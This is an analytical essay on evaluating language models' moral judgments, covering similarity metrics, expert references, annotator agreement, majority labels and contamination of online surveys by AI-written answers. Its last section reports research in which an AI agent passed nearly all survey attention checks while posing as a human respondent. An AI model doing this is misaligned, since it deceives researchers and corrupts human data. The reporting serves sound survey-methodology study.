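| Measure | What it compares | Inversions (of 45 pairs) | Final weight | Non-experts' scores relative to the models' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE | Estimated meaning | 1 | 0.5386 | Moderately lower |
| TF-IDF cosine | Weighted words | 3 | 0.2299 | Slightly lower |
| BLEU | Word sequences | 5 | 0.1547 | Much lower, mostly below 0.2 |
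| Damerau-Levenshtein | Characters | 1 | 0.0768 | Much lower, often near the bottom of the scale |

### What the scores say about the non-experts

The models' overall scores ranged from 0.41 for Claude to 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini. Each score is a weighted average of similarity measures, so although Du and colleagues call it "accuracy", a score of 0.45 does not mean that a model was right 45 per cent of the time. They infer from Claude's low scores that it had trouble capturing deeper meaning, but it may simply have made different points from the experts.

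The non-experts did worst on the two measures that depend most on exact wording. But a BLEU score below 0.2 is not as bad as it looks. When Papineni and colleagues scored two human translators against two professional translations, the native English speaker got 0.26, and the other translator, a native speaker of neither English nor the source language, got 0.19. The best of three commercial translation systems got 0.09. The translators were all working from the same sentences, while people who answer an ethics case also choose which points to make, so they have even less reason to use the same phrases.

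Du and colleagues take the small difference on TF-IDF to suggest that non-experts and models concentrate on similar core content. That may be true, but much of the vocabulary comes from the cases. Anyone who discusses the credit case is likely to mention the student, the postdoc, the notes and the discovery, whichever side they take.

The paper is inconsistent about semantic similarity, the measure with the most weight. The abstract says non-experts "achieve comparable scores", but the results section describes a moderate gap in the models' favour. The results section is more reliable because it discusses the scores directly, but it doesn't make clear how much the gap matters.

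Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, shows why such gaps are hard to interpret. He tested six more recent encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, but pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another. Some encoders give nearly all texts high scores, so a small difference in score can separate a close paraphrase from a barely related sentence. Tacheny could correct for this by using human ratings to convert each encoder's scores to a common scale. Du and colleagues made no such correction, so their scores are reasonable evidence that the models came closer to the expert summaries than the non-experts did, but do not show how much closer in meaning.

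Du and colleagues also found that scores varied widely among the four non-experts. They conclude that this inconsistency, together with the lack of structure in the answers, shows "the limitations of using raw human responses as definitive ground-truth" for complex ethical reasoning. They may well be right, but their experiment could not have tested this, because they treated the expert texts as the ground truth from the start. The scores measure how far apart two texts are, not which one should be the standard. Three of the four measures give the same result whichever text is the reference, so the expert's summary would have scored just as low on them with a non-expert's answer as the reference.

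The variation among the non-experts is a better argument, since anyone who wants a single ground truth has to choose among their answers. But the four may agree about what the postdoc should do even though they write differently, and Du and colleagues did not compare their verdicts. Four people also cannot represent the public, since a fifth might have written like an expert or written almost nothing.

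### The effect of rewriting the texts

Du and colleagues had language models rewrite both the expert and the non-expert texts before scoring anything. The paper prints the models' instructions in full, and they use the credit case as their example.

The instruction for the expert texts was to "keep each section very short". In the example, the long commentary is reduced to five sentences, one per section. The 20-word sentence on key factors lists originality, effort and the difference between intellectual and technical work, and mentions that the research was collaborative. If the other summaries are as short, the non-experts' answers were often longer than the reference, so the brevity penalty had little effect on their BLEU scores. In that case, most of the difference in scores must come from the choice of words and points.

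The instruction for the non-expert texts was to "organize and extend" each answer to at most three times its original length. In the example, the original 30-word answer recommends documenting the discovery, distinguishing the student's breakthrough from the oversight of the project, and acknowledging the postdoc's earlier contributions. The 49-word rewritten version adds two considerations, the hierarchy between student and postdoc and the collaborative nature of the work. It also turns the recommendations into a list of factors to weigh, so a reader can no longer tell what the person thought the laboratory should do.

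The language model's rewriting also changes the score in this example. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the original answer shares four words with the 20-word expert section but no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. The rewritten answer scores about 0.06, largely because it and the expert section both happen to contain the phrase "and the distinction between". The published scores may therefore overstate how closely the non-experts' wording matches the experts', and they partly measure sentences that no non-expert wrote.

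The tested models had a bigger advantage. They were instructed to write as experts in ethical analysis and given the same five sample sentences as the summarising models. A tested model and a summarising model might therefore both begin a section with "Key factors include", as the sample does, and each shared phrase would raise the tested model's score. Du and colleagues do not name the four summarising models. If they were the four tested models, each was partly scored against its own prose. The sample was also a model answer to one of the Georgia cases, and Du and colleagues do not mention excluding that case from the scores.

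*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both groups the same instructions, but here the models' instructions described the format and tone of the texts they had to resemble. The paper on this experiment does not print the non-experts' instructions, but their short, undivided answers suggest that nobody asked them for five sections. The instructions probably explain some of the difference between the groups, but the experiment cannot show how much.

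A comparison with a second expert would have helped, because if another research ethicist had answered the 51 cases from scratch and also scored below the models, the non-experts' low scores would be weak evidence of a lack of expertise. The source of the cases makes this comparison harder. The Georgia cases seem to come from an Emory University project whose panel says on the project's page that it agreed on one recommendation for each case. The published answers therefore leave out any disagreement among the panel's members, whereas the four non-experts answered individually.

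### How the reference text changes a score

Research on summaries suggests that a second expert might have scored low. *References Matter* (2025) uses three collections in which several people had summarised the same documents. The researchers scored each person's summary against the others with ROUGE, a measure of shared word sequences similar to BLEU. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were only 25 to 29, although all the summaries were supposed to be good examples.

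The choice of reference can also change which system ranks first. The researchers ranked the systems against one randomly chosen human summary per document and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings from different references agreed only weakly or moderately, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings based on estimated meaning were more stable. Du and colleagues gave their semantic measure the most weight, so their results should be more stable than they would be with BLEU alone. But the four models' overall scores were within 0.05 of one another, and using a different expert's answers might have reversed their order.

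A text's similarity to a human one is also different from its quality. In *References Matter*, three computational linguistics students rated summaries without knowing who or what had written them, and they typically rated the language models' summaries higher than the human ones. Scoring by similarity to the human summaries could therefore have penalized a system for every improvement on them.

Using more references can bring automatic scores closer to human ratings, as *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) shows for chatbots. In one example, a restaurant customer asks for the bill and the chatbot promises to fetch it. People gave this reply an average rating of 5, but it scored 0.03 on a version of BLEU that uses one- and two-word sequences when the only reference was a question about how the meal had been. With several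 references, including "i'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33. Over the whole dataset, agreement with human ratings improved sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight.

Results from translation and summarization are mixed on whether using more references improves automatic scoring. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) found that better reference translations brought automatic scores closer to human ratings of individual segments, and that using up to seven references per segment helped every measure tested. *SQuALITY* (2022), a study of summaries of long documents, found that extra references made little difference because scores were similar whichever reference was used. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that translations reworded by people were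 better references than the originals, but that using several references was no better than using one.

One plausible explanation is that an extra reference helps only if it covers acceptable answers that the others miss. A waiter can respond to a request for the bill in many ways, and each new example covers a few more. Paraphrases of an existing reference add little, as *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* found by adding them to a set of ordinary translations. The four expert summaries in Du and colleagues' experiment are such paraphrases, since they all condense the same opinion. A better set for the credit case would include independent answers from people who disagree, perhaps one who would give the student full credit, one who would divide it and one who would side with the postdoc. An answer could then score well by resembling any of them, but someone would still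 have to decide which views belonged in the set.

### Newer measures and comparisons without a reference

Newer measures have not replaced the old ones. *References Matter* surveyed recent conference papers on summarisation and found ROUGE in 79 per cent of them. A new measure that counted word sequences, as those from 2002 did, would be hard to justify on accuracy, but such measures are simple, easy to reproduce and take little compute. BERTScore, which appeared in 44 per cent of the papers, matches the words of two texts by their estimated meaning in context, so "boss" could get partial credit for "principal investigator". BLEURT goes further and uses a model that its developers trained on human quality ratings. Both still score an answer by how closely it resembles the reference, so neither can give credit for a good point that the expert missed.

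Other evaluators ask a language model to judge the answer. In about two-thirds of the papers that used such a judge, it had no reference text. Evaluators of moral answers can also give a human or machine judge a rubric of criteria for a good answer.

Kilov and colleagues instead asked people to compare answers to short moral scenarios and say which showed more moral skill. They recruited 22 people through Prolific to write the non-expert answers. Each answered three of the 12 scenarios, giving four to six human answers per scenario. The researchers also generated five answers per scenario with each of six language models, but kept only one of each five because they were so alike. The people comparing answers could recognise good advice in any wording, and a short answer did not automatically lose points.

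## Annotation studies of how far non-experts disagree

Text similarity cannot show whether people who write differently, like the four non-experts in the experiment by Du and colleagues, also disagree. Annotation studies avoid this problem by asking several people (annotators) to label the same items from a fixed list of options, so researchers can count how often the labels match.

### Raw agreement, kappa and Jaccard overlap

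Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. If Anna and Ben label 100 acts "wrong" or "not wrong" and match on 85 of them, their raw agreement is 0.85.

Some of those matches may be luck. If Anna and Ben each call half the acts wrong, labelling at random would still produce about 50 matches. If each calls 90 of the 100 acts wrong, it would produce about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

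κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.70 if Anna and Ben use both labels equally often, but only 0.17 if they each label nine in ten acts "wrong".

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by averaging agreement over all pairs. If Anna and Ben say "wrong" and Chloe says "not wrong", one of the three pairs matches, so the agreement on that item is one third.

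Jaccard overlap measures agreement on questions that allow several answers. It divides the number of options that both people ticked by the number that at least one ticked. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that the postdoc in the laboratory credit case acted wrongly. Anna ticks truthfulness and justice as her reasons, and Ben ticks truthfulness, gratitude and respect. They share one option out of four, so their overlap is 0.25, even though they agree on the verdict and on one of the main reasons.

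Annotators can agree on labels that are wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) compares annotation to other kinds of measurement, which should be both reliable (giving the same result when repeated) and valid (measuring the right thing). Agreement is evidence only of reliability, since annotators may all misunderstand a concept in the same way. Shared errors are also a problem for the jury theorem.

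### Carelessness, unclear wording, assumptions and values

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher asks readers of the laboratory credit case, "Did the postdoc do anything wrong?", and 60 per cent say yes. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, as when a reader confuses the postdoc with the student. Some may come from the wording, if one reader thinks the question is about the postdoc's remark to the principal investigator and another thinks it is about his conduct over several months. Readers may also fill gaps in the story differently. Some may assume, for example, that the team had already planned the successful experiment. Even readers who understand the case and the question in the same way may have different values. One may think that only an original idea earns credit, while another thinks that a night of hard work does too.

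Disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear wording is noise because it doesn't reflect how people judge the case. Disagreement caused by different assumptions about the facts is informative, since it shows that the verdict depends on something the case leaves out, which a good answer would point out. Disagreement caused by different values is genuine moral disagreement, and a better questionnaire should not remove it.

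Harvey and colleagues draw similar distinctions in a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with people from annotation teams. They distinguish between disagreements caused by errors, ambiguous instructions, items that lack necessary information, and subjective judgement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives examples from language research. Annotators may label "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines specify which to choose. Even with clear guidelines, annotators cannot determine whether a slur is hate speech if that depends on who wrote it and the item does not name the writer.

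Harvey and colleagues add a fifth source of trouble, which they call identity, where the annotator does not belong to the group whose judgement the researcher wants. Their example is an AI system answering a question about human preferences. A moral philosopher in a survey of non-experts would cause the same problem, however good their answers were.

When annotators disagree because the question was unclear, replacing them will not help. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work, and refused to pay many annotators after rejecting their labels.

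One way to find out why annotators disagree is to ask them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. Their original answers were identical for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted differing answers they accepted as equally right as agreement, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of a comment, and annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid.

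Another way is to ask the same person the same question again later. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in a large archive of computational linguistics. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with identical views would also disagree with each other about 25 per cent of the time. The tasks were not moral dilemmas, however, and someone torn between two options can change their answer without being careless.

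### Shared verdicts and different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected both verdicts and reasons. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, choosing only short, clear items that seemed to depend on a moral consideration. Three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item.

It is unclear whether the five annotators count as non-experts, because Machidon and colleagues describe their background as broadly Central European but do not say whether they had training in ethics. They warn that the pool does not represent different cultures or the full range of philosophical expertise, and they use its majority verdict as a point of comparison, explicitly not as moral ground truth. The study is therefore good evidence about how a small group labels moral items, but weaker evidence about the public.

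Three annotators chose between two verdicts, with a raw agreement of 0.881 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.755. That raw agreement means all three gave the same verdict on about 82 per cent of the items and split two to one on the rest. High agreement was likely because the items came from ETHICS, which excludes contested dilemmas by design.

The annotators agreed much less about reasons. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they could tick any of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, gratitude and respectfulness. The list goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, none of which always overrides the others. The average Jaccard overlap between annotators was 0.420 for everyday acts and 0.265 for items about duties and excuses.

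Even this overlap could be partly due to chance. Harm accounted for 41.3 per cent of the principles that people ticked for everyday acts, and respectfulness for 18.4 per cent. If two people each picked one principle at random, in the same proportions as the annotators, they would match at least 22 per cent of the time.

Annotators whose reasons overlap little may still agree. Stealing from a friend is harmful, unfair and a breach of trust, and an annotator who ticks only "harm" has not denied the other two. But low overlap makes one annotator's list of reasons a poor answer key, because another annotator who reached the same verdict would often be marked wrong.

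Machidon and colleagues gave the same items to seven language models. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of the time. Their reasons were more similar to one another's than to people's.

| What the annotators and models chose | People with people | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
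| Principles for everyday acts (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles for duties and excuses (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (raw agreement) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason for a verdict about justice (raw agreement) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the items about duties, where people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent) and the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 per cent of the time. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than people did.

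The principles people chose overlapped only slightly less with the models' choices than with other people's, so the comparison needs some care. On duties, a typical annotator's principles overlapped by 0.265 with another annotator's and by 0.235 with a model's. Better evidence that people and models judge on different grounds is that the models differed from people in the same direction, choosing respectfulness more often for everyday acts and general wrongness more often for excuses. A ticked principle also does not prove what led to the verdict, and Machidon and colleagues do not treat the models' stated reasons as the cause of their answers.

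The models and the annotators also sometimes reached different verdicts. In one item, a seller thinks he deserves his customer's recommendation because he sold him a nice truck. All three annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models did not. The scoring counts that against the models, although a reader might well agree with them.

### Dilemmas that divide three annotators

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) used harder items in *Moral Safety in LLMs* to test whether models treat demographic groups fairly. They adapted 100 dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday quandaries. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend, who teaches at the same school, bullying students. The teacher can report the friend or stay silent.

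Three annotators chose an option for each dilemma after reading only the story, then chose again after reading one bad consequence of each option. For example, they read that if the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher eventually loses the job. They also marked which option was better for the person described (the friend, in this example), regardless of which was right.

| Question | Raw agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa | Dilemmas on which all three agreed |
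|---|---|---|---|
| What should be done, from the story alone? | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.32 | 49 of 100 |
| What should be done, given the consequences? | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.36 | 52 of 100 |
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.92 | 94 of 100 |

The last column can be calculated from the pairwise figures, because a two-to-one split always produces two disagreeing pairs. For comparison, three people answering by coin toss would all agree on about 25 dilemmas in 100.

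Different values are the most likely explanation for the annotators' disagreement over what to do. Careless reading cannot explain much of it, because the annotators read the same stories for every question and agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit. Missing facts do not seem to explain it either, since learning the consequences brought all three annotators into agreement on only three more dilemmas overall. The explanation is still not certain, because one consequence per option leaves readers to imagine much else, and "What should be done?" is open to more interpretations than "Who benefits?"

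Shafiei and colleagues settled every disagreement by majority vote. As a result, 51 of the 100 labels for decisions based on the story alone were decided by two votes to one.

### What a majority of three can show

A two-to-one vote is weak evidence of what most people think. Suppose 60 per cent of a population favours option A in a dilemma, 40 per cent favours B, and a researcher asks three people at random. By the same calculation as in the jury theorem, the majority label is A only 64.8 per cent of the time. In the other 35.2 per cent of cases, the dataset records the less popular option as the answer.

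Here 0.6 is the share of people who favour A, not their chance of being right. Three people are too few even if the researcher only wants to know which option is more popular. A majority of five people would favour A only 68 per cent of the time.

Such labels are also hard to reproduce. If a second researcher asked three other people, the two majority labels would match with probability 0.648² + 0.352², or about 54 per cent, which is barely better than chance. A model that always chose the option most people preferred would match only about 65 per cent of these labels, and the rest would count as errors only because of which three people were sampled. Three annotators are therefore far too few for a real dilemma, though they are enough for the clear cases in ETHICS. When 95 per cent of people agree on an item, a majority of three gives the popular answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

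A larger sample solves this problem but not every problem with majority labels. Xu and Jurgens point out that majority voting can go wrong on complex tasks because non-experts may outnumber experts.

### Agreeing with people more than people do

Researchers often compare a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A higher score for the model does not show that it is a better moral judge than a typical person, as the same 60–40 dilemma illustrates.

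If 60 per cent of people favour option A in a dilemma and 40 per cent favour option B, two people chosen at random agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A program that takes no input from the dilemma and always prints "A" agrees with a random person 60 per cent of the time, which is more often than two random people agree with each other.

When opinion is divided unequally between two options, a program that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person more often than two people agree with each other. If a share *p* of people favours the more popular option, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², while the program agrees with a random person with probability *p*. The second probability is larger for any *p* between one half and 1. If *p* is 0.9, for example, two people agree 82 per cent of the time, and the program agrees with a person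 90 per cent of the time. The program has the advantage because it never gives a minority answer, while most people do on some questions.

In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the frontier models agreed with the majority verdict at a rate of up to 0.889, and the annotators agreed with one another at a rate of 0.881. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first compares a model with the majority and the second compares individuals with one another. The kappas are no easier to compare. The best model's kappa against the majority was 0.857 and the annotators' kappa was 0.755, but these figures imply chance agreement of about 22 and 51 per cent respectively. Chance agreement was probably lower for the model because its kappa was calculated on the pooled labels of all five parts of the dataset, which makes accidental matches rarer.

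A fairer comparison scores each person the same way as the model. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) did this with 4,407 statements that someone might consider common sense. The study recruited 2,046 people online, and about 23 of them rated each statement. People disagreed even about familiar sayings. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it.

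Nguyen and colleagues asked people and 35 models whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would. A high score required both siding with the majority and predicting its view correctly, so even a perfect score would only have shown that a model's opinions were popular. People's scores varied so much that the researchers rejected the idea of a single level of "human performance" and instead reported the share of people each model outscored. The best model outscored 64.5 per cent of people, and more than two-thirds of the models fell below the human median. A program that always identified the majority view would have beaten nearly everyone, so these models, many of them now old, did not predict it reliably.

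### Models on questions that split opinion

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond as human opinion becomes more divided. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", with an average of 32 replies each, and kept the verdict and reasons in every reply. Models have probably seen the forum in training and tend to side with whoever tells the story, so the researchers had a language model retell each post in neutral terms. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that the model never recognised as coming from the forum.

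Russo and colleagues had each model judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's. When more than 90 per cent of people agreed, the shares were close. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average. Combining the answers of all the models reduced the difference to about 30 points. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

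Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always gave the more popular verdict. Such a model would be off by 5 points on a dilemma where 95 per cent of people agreed, and by 45 points where 55 per cent did. The dilemmas are spread evenly over the range of consensus, so its average error would be about 25 points, which is also the GPT models' average. The growing gap is therefore weak evidence that models judge hard cases badly. It mainly reflects that one model's answers to the same question, asked 32 times, tend to vary less than the answers of 32 people.

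The models' reasons also relied much more heavily on a few common values than people's did. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each reply and, with the help of five human annotators, grouped them into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's.

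A crowd of strangers would probably mention a wider range of values than ten models, even if each model reasoned as broadly as a typical person. The models' narrower range still matters to someone who asks a model for advice and gets one reply. People mentioned inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children more often than the models did, and a reply about autonomy may leave these out.

Correlation can also overstate agreement when people rate acts on a scale, because it measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line, not whether they are equal. If people's average ratings of three acts are 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1 although only one rating matches.

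Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues. They had 940 people rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations and asked two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict the average ratings. The predictions correlated highly with the averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too favourably and bad acts too harshly.

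The two models also gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently. One model used 9 distinct scores and the other 16, compared with 57 among the human averages. Averages over many people take more values than single answers, so this comparison exaggerates how coarse the models' scores were. But an evaluator who reported only the correlation would have missed both the repeated scores and the extreme ones.

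### Keeping every answer

The main remedy for the faults of majority labels is to keep the whole distribution of answers. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers it to "disagreement", which implies that the answers cannot all be right. She asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels along with information about the annotators, to train models on the variation, and to score models against it.

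A common score of this type is cross-entropy. If a share *h*ᵢ of people chooses option *i* and the model gives that option a probability *m*ᵢ, the cross-entropy is

H = −Σ *h*ᵢ ln *m*ᵢ

Lower scores are better, and a model gets the lowest possible score when its probabilities equal the human shares. In the 60–40 dilemma, a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67, while one that gives A 0.95 scores 1.23. Under majority scoring, both models get the same score because both favour A.

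Older statistical methods were designed to recover one true answer from conflicting labels. Xu and Jurgens trace them to Dawid and Skene in 1979, whose method estimates the true answers and each annotator's error rate together. It treats an annotator who often differs from the others as unreliable and gives their labels less weight. This makes sense for medical images, where a true answer exists. On moral questions, the method would give less weight to a consistent pacifist because most annotators are not pacifists. In their survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens find that the field has been moving away from recovering a single answer and towards predicting individual annotators' labels or the whole distribution of labels.

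Russo and colleagues got a model to imitate a distribution quite well. They worked out how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic, drew many sets of values at random in those proportions, and told the model to judge the dilemma by one set at a time. The average gap between the models' and people's shares fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. The ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent.

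They also merged several such judgements into a single reply and showed it to 100 people alongside an ordinary one. The participants rated the merged reply 0.35 points higher, on a seven-point scale, for reflecting several reasonable perspectives. They rated the two replies almost equally useful and clear, and preferred the merged reply overall only 51.6 per cent of the time.

Distributions have practical drawbacks. They need many respondents, since three people can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. Even with 32 replies, a true share of 60 per cent could easily come out as 45 or 75. A distribution also includes noise, because a careless click counts as much as a considered answer. Plank lists separating noise from opinion as an unsolved problem.

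A distribution of answers describes what people think more faithfully than a majority label does, but it doesn't show which answers are sound. A program could also match the distribution without any moral insight. In the most divided fifth of the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues used, between 40 and 60 per cent of people found the behaviour acceptable. A program that reported an even split for each of these dilemmas would be off by only about 5 points on average, as close as the researchers' own method came on them.

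Suppose a model correctly predicts a 60–40 split over whether the postdoc did anything wrong. If the 40 per cent who defend him assumed that the team had already planned the student's experiment, checking the laboratory's records might show that they were mistaken. If they think instead that whoever leads a project owns its results, the records are irrelevant and the dispute is about whether that principle is fair. The split is the same in both cases, so an evaluator has to read and judge the reasons.

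## Studies of how paid online respondents produce their answers

Reading respondents' reasons helps an evaluator only if the respondents gave their own reasons and had room to explain them. Many non-expert answers come from people who earn a dollar or two for a few minutes' work and could use a chatbot to answer.

### What a short answer shows

A respondent who writes two sentences about the laboratory credit case may have nothing to add, or she may think the researcher is paying for only two sentences. Her answer looks the same either way, so researchers cannot tell from it how well she can reason.

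Typical conditions in paid online surveys favour short answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid respondents $1.25 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. When asked how drone operators should handle personal data, respondents who showed no sign of using AI wrote a median of 12 words. Typing the expert commentary on the credit case would take at least 25 minutes at 40 words a minute. Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Synthetic and Human Responses* that most open-ended survey questions draw short and fairly similar answers, so the short non-expert answers in Du and colleagues' experiment are not unusual.

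Asking people not to use AI can change what they write. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) had 720 workers on Prolific summarise medical abstracts in at least 100 words. They randomly assigned the workers to nine versions of the task, which differed in whether the instructions discouraged AI use and whether workers could copy and paste. Among summaries that seemed human-written, a direct request not to use AI lowered the share of essential keywords by 6.2 per cent. The request may have made people less thorough. It may also have stopped some workers from submitting AI-assisted summaries that would have passed as human-written.

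The interface also affects the quality of answers. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk, 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. An evaluator who saw only these answers might wrongly conclude that the workers could not reason about privacy.

There is less evidence about how pay affects AI use. Xu and Malkin found no significant difference in AI use between a five-minute and a ten-minute survey, but they paid the same hourly rate for both. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants. It runs until the end of December 2026 and has no results yet.

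A researcher could test whether short answers reflect the person or the task by giving the credit case to randomly chosen groups under different conditions. One group might get five minutes and no guidance, while another gets half an hour's pay, a minimum length and a follow-up question about what the postdoc could say in his defence. If the second group raised many more of the considerations in the expert commentary, the task would explain much of the first group's brevity. Giving some ethicists the five-minute version would also help.

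### Estimates of AI-written answers

Paid respondents can also save effort by having a chatbot write for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published an early estimate of how often this happens. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract and collected 46 different summaries. They trained a classifier to detect AI text, using human summaries from a 2019 study and summaries generated by ChatGPT. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be AI-written. With a probability threshold of 98 per cent, the number fell to 15 (33 per cent).

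The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is some evidence against false alarms, but five cases are few. The researchers chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate may not apply to a question such as "Did the postdoc do anything wrong?"

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34 per cent of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The sample was about 800 users of the online platform Prolific, and fewer than 10 per cent said they did so very frequently, according to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024). The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many used AI when they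 found the instructions unclear. The 34 per cent counts people who sometimes use AI, so the share of AI-written answers in any one survey could be much lower.

Xu and Malkin measured AI use in one survey in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it, for example by pasting text into every open question. This caught 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 per cent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 per cent). With only 50 people, the Prolific figure is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 19 per cent. The method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

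Detecting AI-written answers from the text alone is unreliable. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used several language models to look for them in seven surveys. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 31 per cent of answers from 2023 and 2024, against 6 per cent of answers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40 per cent of the 2021 answers, though people presumably wrote nearly all of them.

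Completion speed is also a poor guide to whether a respondent used AI. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing AI-written ones, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But the respondents Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant.

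### AI agents that complete whole surveys

An AI agent can also fill in a survey without a person reading it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch people who are not reading. Passing such checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that this result does not show how many respondents are agents. They add that an agent on a platform such as Prolific would have to maintain a credible account over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

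Two preprints from 2026 tried to measure how common AI agents are among online respondents and got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 per cent elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6 to 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

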